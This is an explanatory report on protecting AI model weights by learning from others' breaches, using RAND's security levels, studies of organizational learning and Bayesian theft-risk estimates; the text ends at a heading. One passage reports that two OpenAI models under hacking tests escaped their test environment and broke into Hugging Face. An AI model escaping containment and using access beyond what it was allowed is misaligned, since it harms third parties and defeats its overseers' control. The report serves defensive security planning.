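# Learning from other organizations' breaches, near misses and red-team exercises to protect AI model weights

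## Why look to other organizations' breaches instead of one's own?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers using a very large body of data until the model performs well. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models on servers closed to outsiders and sell access to the outputs. Anyone else with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's permission or knowledge.

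Organizations often improve their security after a theft. Learning this way is damaging, but it works tolerably well when the victim can recover. A developer may not get that chance with model weights, because its first serious loss may be a decisive theft, meaning the theft of a complete, usable copy of a leading model's weights, which nobody can undo. Developers therefore have to learn largely from what has happened to others. Changing one's own practice because of what happened to another organization is known as vicarious learning.

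### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the US research organization RAND (2024), is the fullest public study of the problem. It examines what it would take to protect weights from different kinds of attacker. It focuses on weights because they condense everything that goes into a model. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and reproducing such a model independently would require the computing power, data and algorithms behind it.

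A thief who has the weights needs only two more things to run the model: enough computing power and the architecture, which is the model's structure before training. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). At that price, the money spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights because many engineers have to know it, one of them could memorize it and take it out that way, and an attacker might infer it from the weights.

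Weights are also more convenient to steal than a company's know-how, because they are a set of files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that know-how is scattered across source code, documents, conversations and human expertise. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and RAND thought that this size would help defenders spot or block copying. But the developer cannot just keep the files offline, since paying customers expect the model to answer at any hour. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, describes commercial models as spread over rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites.

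A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them. A thief with a private copy escapes this supervision. They could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists this danger alongside the commercial and national losses.

### Why nobody can take a copy back

Many digital losses are partly reversible. A bank can sometimes recall a fraudulent payment, and a company can cancel a leaked password, which makes the thief's copy useless. A company can also cancel access tokens, which are strings of characters that let a program log in. In 2024, Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets, revoked some users' tokens because an intruder may have reached them, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on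 its Spaces platform*.

A developer cannot disable stolen weights. A password works only while some system accepts it, but a thief can run a model on any suitable machine they own or rent. Developers who publish their weights deliberately have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that once the public can download a model, nobody can withdraw all the copies or make their holders install safety updates. A thief who keeps the copy secret leaves fewer copies to find, but the developer then has no idea where to look.

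Legal takedown requests are a small exception. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, observed that their usefulness depends on a model's size and use, because large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres. The authorities might therefore have some power over a criminal gang that rents its chips, but they would have very little over a state with its own data centres.

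RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two statements are compatible if leaks are counted separately from break-ins.

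Two intrusions in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, complicate the count. The Russian business outlet Инк, citing the company's statement of 9 November, reported that the compromised data included model weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, mentioned "partially created" models among the material the intruders reached in the earlier attack. Neither outlet identified the models, and Fireworks' business is giving developers access to open ones. The case is therefore evidence that intruders do reach weights, but it is hardly a decisive theft.

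A theft may also go unnoticed, since most intrusions by the most advanced attackers remain undiscovered for years, according to RAND. Stolen weights do lose value as better models appear, and by November 2025 openly downloadable models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

### The usual cycle, and where it breaks

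Most organizations learn about security from their own breaches. An intruder gets in, the victim investigates, and the findings lead to money and authority for changes that somebody had probably wanted all along. Hugging Face's response to its 2024 leak followed this sequence. The company revoked the tokens, then hired outside forensic experts to investigate and help review its practices. It then abolished tokens shared across whole organizations because they made activity hard to trace. It also introduced a dedicated key management system and announced that it would phase out its older, broader types of token. Hugging Face still had its platform and users, so the changes protected the same assets that had been at risk.

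An incident can also change what a company is willing to give up. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models when they escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI responded with strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", according to a company post quoted in Conger's *Autonomous Threat*. Such controls would have slowed research before the incident too, but the incident gave OpenAI a concrete reason to accept the delay.

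The cycle fails at its first step when a theft is decisive. The developer can still investigate and spend, which may well protect the next model but does nothing for the stolen one. The cycle depends on the usually unstated assumption that the victim survives the first loss with the valuable asset still in its possession.

Even where that assumption holds, the cycle can be too slow. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks discovered its first breach on 6 October and hired Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. On 24 October, intruders reached the company's development machines by a different route, through the outside cloud provider that hosted the machines. Fireworks had only eighteen days between the two events to find out what went wrong and close every other way in.

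### Whom the protection has to stop

How much a developer needs to learn depends on the attacker it expects. RAND's study describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each based on the strongest type of attacker that a system at that level should withstand. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has the protections of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker that the system should stop |
|---|---|
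| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

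RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the relevant attacks, but uses the weaker "plausibly" for SL5. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

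Estimates of how secure developers are today are mostly guesswork. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but stressed that no company had said so publicly. If that is roughly right, current defences fall well short of what would stop the most capable states. RAND expected some of the highest-level measures to take years, and even the SL3 controls in its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) would take six to twelve months to install. A developer that starts only after suffering a loss would therefore lack these protections until then, and for months or years afterwards.

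The scale is itself based on other organizations' experience. RAND listed 38 ways an attacker might get at weights and, for each, looked for a real attack that had succeeded against another organization. One of its examples is the breach at LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords. The attackers began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years. An AI developer can check its employees' home computers for that kind of weakness before it suffers a breach itself.

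But as RAND acknowledged, this method has a built-in bias toward attacks that become public. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so RAND supplemented the public cases with expert testimony. Other organizations' breaches are most informative about attackers at SL1 to SL3 and much less so about those at SL4 and SL5, who are the most likely to carry out a decisive theft from a well-defended developer.

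### Five substitutes, and one lesson at first hand

Five sources of evidence might teach an organization some of what it would learn from a breach of its own: sharing bodies, published accounts of breaches in any industry, incidents at other AI developers, near misses and red-team exercises. Sharing bodies include the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which firms in one sector exchange news of threats. Much of that news consists of indicators, which are technical traces of an attack, such as an address or a file fingerprint, that others can search for in their own systems. Other AI developers are peers, meaning organizations with similar assets, systems and attackers. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a late defence. In a red-team exercise, authorized attackers pursue a realistic goal, such as copying the weights,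 and the organization finds out whether its defenders notice and respond. A penetration test is a narrower exercise in which authorized testers search for exploitable weaknesses in a defined set of systems.

The last row of the table covers minor breaches, which are actual intrusions or leaks at the developer itself that fall short of a decisive theft. The ratings are rough, and individual cases will differ from them.

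| Source of the lesson | Who bears the loss | Match with the developer's own systems | How soon the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing bodies | Another member | Partial; best where members use the same software or face the same attacker | Possibly within days, once a member detects and reports an attack |
| Accounts of breaches elsewhere | An organization in any industry | Loose; the way in may carry over, the assets seldom do | Weeks to years |
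| Incidents at other AI developers | A peer | Close, though the peer may withhold details | Days to months, if the peer discloses anything |
| Near misses | Nobody, or almost nobody | Exact if the event was the developer's own | At once, if someone recognizes it |
| Red-team exercises | Nobody; the developer pays for the exercise | Exact for the systems, simulated for the attacker | Whenever the developer schedules one |
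| Minor breach | The developer, which survives it | Exact, with a real attacker | Unpredictable, and perhaps never |

The breaches that do a developer the least harm also tend to be the least relevant to its systems. It can study a breach at a bank or a retailer without losing anything itself, but someone has to work out whether the same attack would succeed against a cluster of AI chips. That work can start with asking whether the developer's own systems are vulnerable. After the theft of more than $6 billion in assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, contacted banks that had lost nothing themselves to find out whether their systems had vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026).

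US agencies already share warnings about a related threat, distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of another. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were using distillation against leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation imitates a model without taking its weights, so a developer that acted on the warning might get better at spotting suspicious customers but remain just as exposed to an intruder on its servers.

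Peer incidents fit better, and reports of them can arrive fast. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, the same week the company detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models. It reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and it attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system. Other developers learned that the system was OpenAI's only on 21 July, when Axios published *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). First accounts can also be wrong about the damage, so a developer that reads them and never returns to the case may learn the wrong lesson. UA.News reported that when Fireworks told its partners of unauthorized access on 2 November, it was initially believed to affect only synthetic test data. Four days later the company warned that real customer records might have leaked, and the list of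 compromised data was not final until 8 November.

Red-team exercises are the only entry in the table whose timing the developer controls. RAND introduces them at SL2 and makes them more demanding at each level. At SL3 it calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code. At SL4 it also calls for testers with experience of intelligence agencies and for deliberate attempts to extract the weights. These exercises test the developer's real systems, which an account of another company's breach cannot do, but the skill of the testers the developer can hire limits how well the exercises imitate a hostile state.

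A minor breach of the developer's own systems has neither of these weaknesses, because the attacker is real and the developer keeps sole possession of its best model. Such a breach becomes a warning shot if people notice it and act on it before a much larger harm occurs. But a developer cannot arrange for a minor breach, and it cannot be sure that one will come before the decisive theft. An attacker skilled enough to take the weights has good reason to avoid alerting the developer beforehand.

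## Do organizations learn from other organizations' failures?

A developer gains from other organizations' breaches only if it changes something after hearing about them. Most research on whether organizations do this comes from industries with long public records of failure, such as banking, aviation and rocket launches. Security is harder to study because many firms don't disclose their breaches and few publish how well they protect themselves. Organizations generally seem to respond to failures elsewhere, though less than they respond to their own. How much they respond depends largely on whether they hear about a failure and think it applies to them.

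### Banks, rockets and operating theatres

In one of the more direct tests, *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, Kim and Miner (2007) examined whether US banks were more likely to survive after other institutions had failed or nearly failed. They looked separately at troubled banks and troubled thrifts, which are savings institutions that lend mainly for homes. Survival is a demanding measure because a bank can study a rival's collapse closely and still not make the changes it needs to survive.

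Trouble in a bank's local market improved its chances of survival more than trouble elsewhere, whether the troubled institution was a bank or a thrift. Kim and Miner read this as support for the idea that a lesson must be both accessible and applicable to be useful. A banker hears more about a local collapse than about one in another state, and the local collapse may well have been caused by economic conditions that both banks share. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a local market is probably the organizations that share its suppliers, hardware and attackers.

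Banks also learned more from other banks' near-failures than from their failures, although thrifts learned equally from both. A near-failure here means serious trouble that the institution survives, so it resembles a minor breach more than a near miss. Banks may learn more from near-failures because a bank that recovers shows its rivals what worked as well as what went wrong, and its managers are still around to explain it. A developer that has survived a limited breach could teach its peers in the same way. But US banks file public accounts every quarter, which lets rivals see trouble that an AI developer could hide.

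*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organizations launching rockets learned more from failures than from successes and retained those lessons longer. *Making the Most of Failure*, a strategy+business article about the research, reports that it covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. After a year, organizations retained 89% of the knowledge they had gained from failures but only 34% of what they had gained from successes. If knowledge continued to fade at those rates, half of what they learned from a failure would remain after about six years, while half of what they learned from a success would be gone in under eight months. These figures describe what organizations learned from their own launches, so they cannot show how long lessons from other organizations' failures would last.

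This line of research also has a statistical problem. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's paper among several that use a common method, and shows that the method can find learning where there is none. The method uses an organization's running totals of past successes and past failures to predict whether its next attempt will fail. The researchers tested it on 1,000 randomly generated outcomes, each with a 1% chance of failure, so that nothing could be learned from one attempt to the next. The method still found that accumulated failures made another failure less likely. When they repeated this with 1,000 random data sets, the method produced falsely significant results far more often than the 5% that significance tests allow.

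The fault comes from how the totals of past successes and failures change between one failure and the next. In the attempts after an organization's second failure, up to and including its third, the total of past failures stays at two while the total of past successes rises with every attempt. This sequence can end only in a failure, so within it a higher number of past successes always goes with a higher chance of failure. The calculation then makes past failures appear to bring the risk back down. The running totals also don't settle around a fixed value, which makes the usual significance tests unreliable.

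The same researchers then studied US liver transplants. The common method showed strong apparent learning in the real records, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data made to resemble them. They preferred a simpler test of whether a patient's death within a day of surgery changes the outcome of the next transplant at the same centre. Across roughly 111,600 operations between 1989 and 2011, they found no sign of improvement. If anything, the next patient after a death was about 70% more likely to die within a day, though the margin of error was wide. They stress that this does not refute the earlier studies, some of which differ from the common method in ways that may reduce the problem.

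Findings about other organizations' failures may be somewhat more reliable. The built-in error arises because each new failure adds to the organization's own total, which a rival's failure does not affect. But rivals' failures also accumulate over the same years in which equipment improves, rules tighten and other changes make the industry safer, so it is hard to separate their effects.

Individual professionals also seem to learn from colleagues' failures. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) describes a study of heart surgeons in which other surgeons' failures, combined with a surgeon's own, improved later results. It says that surgeons' own failures also helped, but *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports that past successes improved a surgeon's results and past failures worsened them. The title of the surgeon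 study, *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, fits the second account better. People may find it easier to examine a mistake honestly when somebody else made it.

However, seeing more failures at other organizations can slow learning. *All failures are not made equal* (Angeli, Meeus and Metz, 2021) examined every company that recalled a medical device between 2009 and 2018. Companies learned a good deal from their own recalls, but minor recalls helped them prevent only minor ones, and serious recalls only serious ones. Companies whose peers had many minor recalls learned more slowly from minor failures. A security team that receives a constant stream of reports of small incidents from other developers might likewise stop giving them much thought.

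Outside bodies can also draw the lesson for an organization. *No Firm Is an Island*, a study of a worldwide sample of large airlines between 1981 and 2011, finds that bodies with influence over a whole industry are a major driver of improvement. How quickly airlines learned from failures depended on how strongly and actively these bodies monitored them. An airline may become safer because a regulator read an accident report and demanded a change, even if nobody at the airline read it. Outside pressure might help explain why some industries improve much more than others. Dahlin and colleagues note that the risk of dying in a car accident halved over 25 years and the risk of train accidents fell by 70%, while estimates of the risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. They attribute part of that rise to new definitions and better measurement, but see little or no underlying improvement.

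### Evidence from security

Research on security breaches supports the same conclusion, but less directly. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance Evidence from Data Breaches*, found that after a peer's data breach, firms that had not been breached later had fewer material weaknesses in their internal controls. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's financial controls serious enough that a significant error could enter its accounts. The result also held when counting only information technology weaknesses. These firms were also more likely to have a cybersecurity expert among their top managers after the peer's breach.

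Material weaknesses are an indirect measure of security because they concern the reliability of a company's accounts. A company could remove one by tightening the rules on who can alter its accounting software, yet still leave a research server open to the internet. The measure also depends on what managers and auditors find and report. Hiring a security expert is a more direct measure, but the expert may not make the company harder to break into. Ashraf's result is therefore decent evidence that boards and executives notice peers' breaches, but much weaker evidence that their companies become harder to attack as a result.

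Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, measured firms' defences more directly by counting their security products. They took 102 US organizations that had publicly disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 and matched each with another of similar size in the same narrow industry category that had reported no attack. They used a commercial database to identify which security products each organization had in 2018 and 2022.

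They paid particular attention to the four product types they consider most important: firewalls, systems that control who can log in to what, protection for individual computers, and systems that gather security records from across a network and flag suspicious activity. They also counted how many of five broad security functions each firm covered: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering afterwards. The table gives the averages.

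| Measure | Attacked firms, 2018 to 2022 | Matched firms, 2018 to 2022 | Extra gain at attacked firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core categories covered, out of 4 | 1.31 to 1.91 | 1.41 to 1.37 | 0.64 |
| Security functions covered, out of 5 | 1.54 to 2.42 | 1.51 to 1.93 | 0.46 |
| All product categories covered, out of 12 | 1.87 to 4.31 | 2.01 to 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Number of security products | 2.43 to 6.51 | 2.46 to 5.11 | 1.43 (not statistically significant) |

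The last column subtracts the change at the matched firms from the change at the attacked firms, which removes any trend that affected both groups equally. Coverage of the four core categories rose by 0.60 at the attacked firms and fell by 0.04 at the matched firms, a difference of 0.64. The fall is too small to distinguish from no change. The database also changed how it classified products between 2018 and 2022, so the change within either group is hard to interpret. Comparing the groups is more reliable because the same classification applied to both in each year.

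The victims extended their core defences while similar firms did not. Hajizada and colleagues did not test whether the similar firms knew of the attacks, so we can't tell from this result whether firms that hear about an attack learn from it. If news of ransomware prompted every firm to buy more protection, subtracting the similar firms' change from the victims' would remove that effect along with the other common trends. The similar firms did broaden their coverage on the wider measures. Some of that growth could be vicarious learning, but it could equally be due to cheaper software, pressure from insurers or the new classification.

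The comparison isolates the additional effect of being attacked, which appears substantial. Even so, the attacked firms covered fewer than two of the four core categories on average in 2022, and a firm that owns a product may not have set it up properly. The study is a working paper, and its sample contains only attacks that became public.

Firms can also end up with similar defences without learning from anyone's failure. Hajizada and colleagues mention earlier research on information security managers in Finland, who followed other firms when choosing products. A manager can copy a peer's purchases without knowing whether they ever stopped an attack, or whether the peer had suffered one.

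### First-hand and second-hand experience

Flood insurance allows a cleaner comparison between direct and second-hand experience, although it concerns homeowners rather than organizations. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) tracked insurance policies across most of the United States before and after large regional floods. The government sets the price of insurance, which barely changes after a flood. Public maps show which properties are at risk, and most communities have decades of flood records, so a new flood adds little information. A jump in purchases afterwards therefore mostly reflects a change in how likely people think another flood is.

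In flooded communities, the number of flood insurance policies per person peaked at 9% above its earlier level in the year after the flood. It then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The decline took about 15 years when measured with a longer data series and a broader definition of a flooded area, according to the American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016).

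Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more insurance. The increase was 2.8% to 3.6% over the first five years, about a third of the increase in flooded communities. Once Gallagher accounted for television markets, most of the effect of distance from the flood disappeared, except in the counties right next to the flooded area. Local stations in markets with a flood carried more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere, so people in the dry communities seem to have learned about the floods largely from the news.

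The second-hand response lasted about six years, compared with nine for direct experience. Second-hand lessons may not fade faster, though, because a small effect becomes impossible to distinguish from zero sooner than a large one, even if both shrink at the same rate.

Gallagher tested whether homeowners behaved as if they remembered the whole flood record. Someone with a perfect memory would estimate the yearly chance of a flood as (S + α) / (t + α + β), where S is the number of floods so far, t is the number of years on record, and α and β represent the person's beliefs before seeing any record. Without those initial beliefs, the estimate for a town with five floods in fifty years is 10%. A sixth flood the next year raises it only to about 12%, because the record is already long.

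The sharp rise and quick decline in purchases are easier to explain if people give older years less weight. If each year counts for only 90% as much as the year after it, the same town's estimate would jump from roughly 10% to 19% after a new flood, then gradually return to 10% over about six years without another flood. Gallagher found that versions of the calculation that gave older years less weight in this way always matched the data best.

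The arrival of new residents may also explain the decline. Purchases dropped back faster in communities with growing populations, where more of the residents had arrived after the flood, although counties with high migration showed no clear difference. Similarly, a security team whose members change jobs every few years could lose a lesson even if everyone who learned it remembers it. Managers can speed up the loss. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai warned that managers may fire people or replace an entire workforce when they should be studying the failure. *Change at Last, but When Does Change Last?*, a later work by Madsen and Desai, considers what keeps employees' attention on a past failure, since some organizations lose the knowledge and repeat the same mistakes.

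Gallagher's most awkward result for vicarious learning is that homeowners in dry areas responded no more strongly when the flood had struck the county whose flood history most resembled their own. They reacted to the news of a flood, apparently without considering how relevant it was to their own homes. Companies employ specialists who can judge relevance, but executives and boards also watch the news. They could approve a larger security budget after a spectacular theft that used an unfamiliar method than after an obscure one that exploited software the company runs every day.

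### Why lessons go missing

According to Dahlin and colleagues, learning requires opportunity, motivation and ability. Opportunity means having the information and the time to use it, motivation is the willingness to act, and ability is the skill to change what one does. A company that lacks any of the three can fail to learn from another company's experience.

Information about failures is often missing. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, points out that observers mostly see the organizations that survived, and that books and the business press concentrate on successful ones. This can make risky practices look better than they are. In a hypothetical industry, 100 firms follow a cautious practice and each earn 5. Another 100 follow a risky practice, and half of them earn 15 while the other half lose 5 and close. Both groups average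 5, but anyone who looks only at the surviving firms will see cautious ones earning 5 and risky ones earning 15, and may conclude that caution is a mistake.

Breaches rarely put companies out of business, so the security failures missing from the record are mostly ones that victims conceal or never discover. The effect is similar, because a developer that skips slow security checks and releases its models sooner looks well run as long as nobody knows of a theft. Dahlin and colleagues call such cases spurious successes, in which a bad process happens to produce a good result. The bias is probably severe for attacks by the most capable groups, whose operations rarely become public.

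Mitsuhashi (2012), in *Almost identical experience biases in vicarious learning*, studied errors at Japanese companies that run nuclear power plants. The results support the idea that managers, who have limited attention, give less of it to an outside event that is almost identical to one they already know, whether from their own plant or someone else's. This would help explain why a plant repeats an error that others have already made, even when the earlier failure is public.

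That is compatible with the finding that banks learned most from trouble nearby, because Kim and Miner looked at how close the other institution was to the bank, while Mitsuhashi looked at how closely a new event resembled earlier ones. An AI developer could easily skim a tenth report of stolen passwords at a rival, even though a rival is the most relevant kind of organization to learn from. But attackers' repeated success with this method is a reason to check for the same weakness.

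People can also dismiss an accident elsewhere by dwelling on how the site, equipment or staff differed from their own and concluding that it could not happen to them. The safety researchers Richard Cook and David Woods called this "distancing through differencing" in a 2006 book chapter. Their main example was a chemical fire at a manufacturing plant, where people had discounted an earlier, similar fire at one of the company's plants abroad. An AI developer could always find some difference between itself and the victim of a breach, such as the victim's use of another cloud provider, smaller security team or less valuable models, even if that difference had no bearing on how the attacker got in.

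Together, these explanations can account for almost any failure to respond. A company that did not respond to a breach elsewhere might not have heard of it, or might have thought it too familiar or too foreign. The explanations are useful only when there is evidence about which of them applied in a particular case.

### Home Depot after Target

The US retailer Home Depot is a good test case because it suffered a major breach shortly after a very similar one at another retailer, Target. On 19 December 2013 Target announced that thieves had stolen customers' payment card data. They had got in through a refrigeration contractor's account and put malicious software on the tills. In September 2014 Home Depot confirmed a breach that had begun in April. It later said that the thieves had got in with a supplier's username and password and had taken the details of about 56 million cards.

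Home Depot almost certainly knew about the breach at Target, and investors in other retailers reacted to it. *Birds of a feather* (Kashmiri, Nicol and Hsu, 2016) examined 168 other publicly listed US retailers and found that the news hurt their share prices. How much it hurt a retailer depended partly on how similar the retailer was to Target in size and products, and partly on its technical ability to prevent a similar breach. Investors appear to have been asking whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, which other retailers' managers also needed to ask. The alarm was brief, however, and over the following six months these retailers' shares performed about as well as those of similar-sized firms in other industries. The cost of such an attack was also public by August 2014, when Target was reporting breach-related expenses of $148 million for a single quarter.

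Denrell's explanation therefore does not fit this case. Mitsuhashi's is possible, because thefts of card data from shops were nothing new by 2013, but no specific evidence supports it. There is some evidence of distancing. Former employees told the New York Times in 2014 that when asked for security software and training, managers had replied that the company sold hammers. If that is accurate, the managers saw Home Depot as a different kind of business from the ones that needed strong security, even though it processed millions of card payments. But these recollections were reported after Home Depot's own breach, and they do not show how anyone there reacted to the breach at Target.

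Home Depot's timetable suggests a simpler explanation. The company said that in January 2014, within weeks of Target's announcement, it had started a project to encrypt payment data in its stores. It finished the work in its US stores on 13 September, five days after confirming the breach. Whatever managers had thought before, the company was already acting on the right lesson when the thieves arrived. In the terms that Dahlin and colleagues use, it had the information but not enough time to finish the work.

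Home Depot's breach is well known because the company acted too late on the lesson of Target's. Retailers that read about Target, closed the same gap and were not breached got no comparable attention, so this one case cannot show how often such learning works. It does show that recognizing a lesson promptly may not be enough, because the fix can take months. Home Depot needed about eight months to encrypt card data in its shops, and RAND estimates that installing the SL3 controls on model weights would take six to twelve months.

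## How much should another developer's breach change a developer's own estimate of risk?

A peer's breach should change a developer's estimate of the chance that someone will steal the developer's own weights in the coming year, even if nobody there has ever written that estimate down. Simple statistics can give a rough size for the change. They also show which assumptions matter most, which is probably more useful than the number itself because nobody has measured the inputs.

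### What a clean record proves

Suppose eight leading developers have each operated for three years without having their weights stolen, for a total of 24 developer-years. These numbers are illustrative, though not far from the public record of confirmed thefts.

When no one in a drug trial has a feared side effect, medical researchers use the rule of three to estimate how common it could still be. If an event has not happened in n observations, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 24 developer-years without a theft, the limit is 12.5% a year, or one theft per developer every eight years.

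The rule uses three because, if thefts happen at random at a steady yearly rate r, the chance of seeing none in n developer-years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If the rate were above 12.5%, the chance of 24 developer-years without a theft would therefore be below 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule only for samples above 30, but the error at 24 is small. Treating each developer-year as a yes-or-no trial gives an exact limit of 11.7%.

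The limit also depends on how much confidence the developer wants. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for levels other than 95%, and at 50% confidence the same 24 years would limit the rate to 2.9%. The limit is not a best guess, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are. The rule would give a developer with only one year without a theft a limit of three thefts a year, because one year is too short to support a lower limit.

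All of this assumes that somebody would have noticed and reported every theft. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries to illustrate the problem: if 99% of a city's residents report none, that is much better evidence of safety than if only 10% do. Weight theft is probably closer to the second case, since victims may miss a theft or conceal it. If only 30% of thefts would become known, 24 developer-years provide as much evidence as 7.2 developer-years in which every theft would become known, and the limit rises to about 42%.

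Outsiders cannot tell the true share. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that US congressman Ro Khanna had asked five American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for data on every known attempt to access their weights illegally. Full answers might improve the estimate more than several more years without a reported breach would, but they could not include thefts the companies had missed.

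### Borrowing other developers' experience

A developer deciding what to spend needs a best guess as well as a limit, and a way to give its own record more weight than its peers'. Banks have a similar problem with rare losses such as frauds and system failures. According to *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009), they often take a weighted average of the loss rates in their own records and in outside records, with experts choosing the weight. That method fails where nobody has recorded a theft, because it would estimate the rate as zero.

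The gamma-Poisson model avoids this by starting from a prior, the range of rates the developer considers plausible before looking at the record. A gamma distribution describes that range, and a Poisson distribution describes how likely each number of thefts is at a given rate. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (2009) sets out a version for banks that bases the prior on outside data and then adjusts it using the bank's own losses. *Dynamic operational risk* (2009) credits the approach to Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich.

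AI developers have too few known thefts to set a prior that way, so a version for model weights has to bring in peers' experience separately. It uses these quantities:

- a and b describe the prior. They work like a memory of a thefts in b years, so the starting estimate is a/b.
- T is the number of years the developer has operated without a known theft.
- S is the peers' combined developer-years, and k is the number of known thefts in that time.
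- w is the relevance weight. At 0 the developer ignores its peers, and at 1 it treats their years as its own.

The developer's estimated yearly rate of theft is then:

(a + wk) / (b + T + wS)

The formula comes from multiplying three functions of the unknown rate r. The prior is proportional to r^(a−1) × e^(−br). The chance of T years without a theft is e^(−rT). The chance of k thefts among the peers is proportional to r^k × e^(−rS), and raising this to the power w makes it count for less. The product is another gamma distribution, whose average is the formula above.

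In this example, a = 0.5, b = 10, T = 3, S = 24 and w = 0.5. The developer starts from an estimate of 5% a year. Its own three years without a theft and its peers' 24, which count at half weight, lower that to 0.5/25, or 2%. One theft at a peer adds 0.5 to the numerator and doubles the estimate to 4%. Each of the other rows below changes only one assumption. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Assumption | Estimate with no peer theft | Estimate after one peer theft |
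|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Only half of the developer's own thefts and 30% of peers' would become known | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Firmer prior (a = 2, b = 40) | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| Peers barely relevant (w = 0.1) | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Peers fully relevant (w = 1) | 1.4% | 4.1% |

Clean years are weaker evidence of safety when thefts may go unseen. The developer's own three years count as 1.5, and its peers' 24 count as 7.2 before the relevance weight halves that figure. Both estimates rise, so the risk is higher than it looks when secrecy is ignored. One peer theft still doubles the estimate, because the theft multiplies it by a factor of 1 + wk/a, which does not depend on the number of years.

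The firmer prior also starts at 5%, but it carries the weight of 40 years of observations instead of 10, so the same theft raises the estimate by only a quarter. Two security chiefs could disagree about the same news mainly because one was more confident in the earlier estimate. Much confidence seems hard to justify here, given how deeply RAND's experts disagreed about stopping the strongest attackers.

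The last two rows are less intuitive. The estimate after one theft is about 4% no matter how relevant the peers are, because one theft in 24 years is a rate of 4.2%, close to the 3.8% that the developer would estimate without looking at its peers. In this example, the weight mostly determines how much reassurance the developer took from its peers before the theft. The weight would matter more after a second theft, when the estimate would be 4.5% with a weight of 0.1 and 6.8% with a weight of 1.

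### What should set the relevance weight

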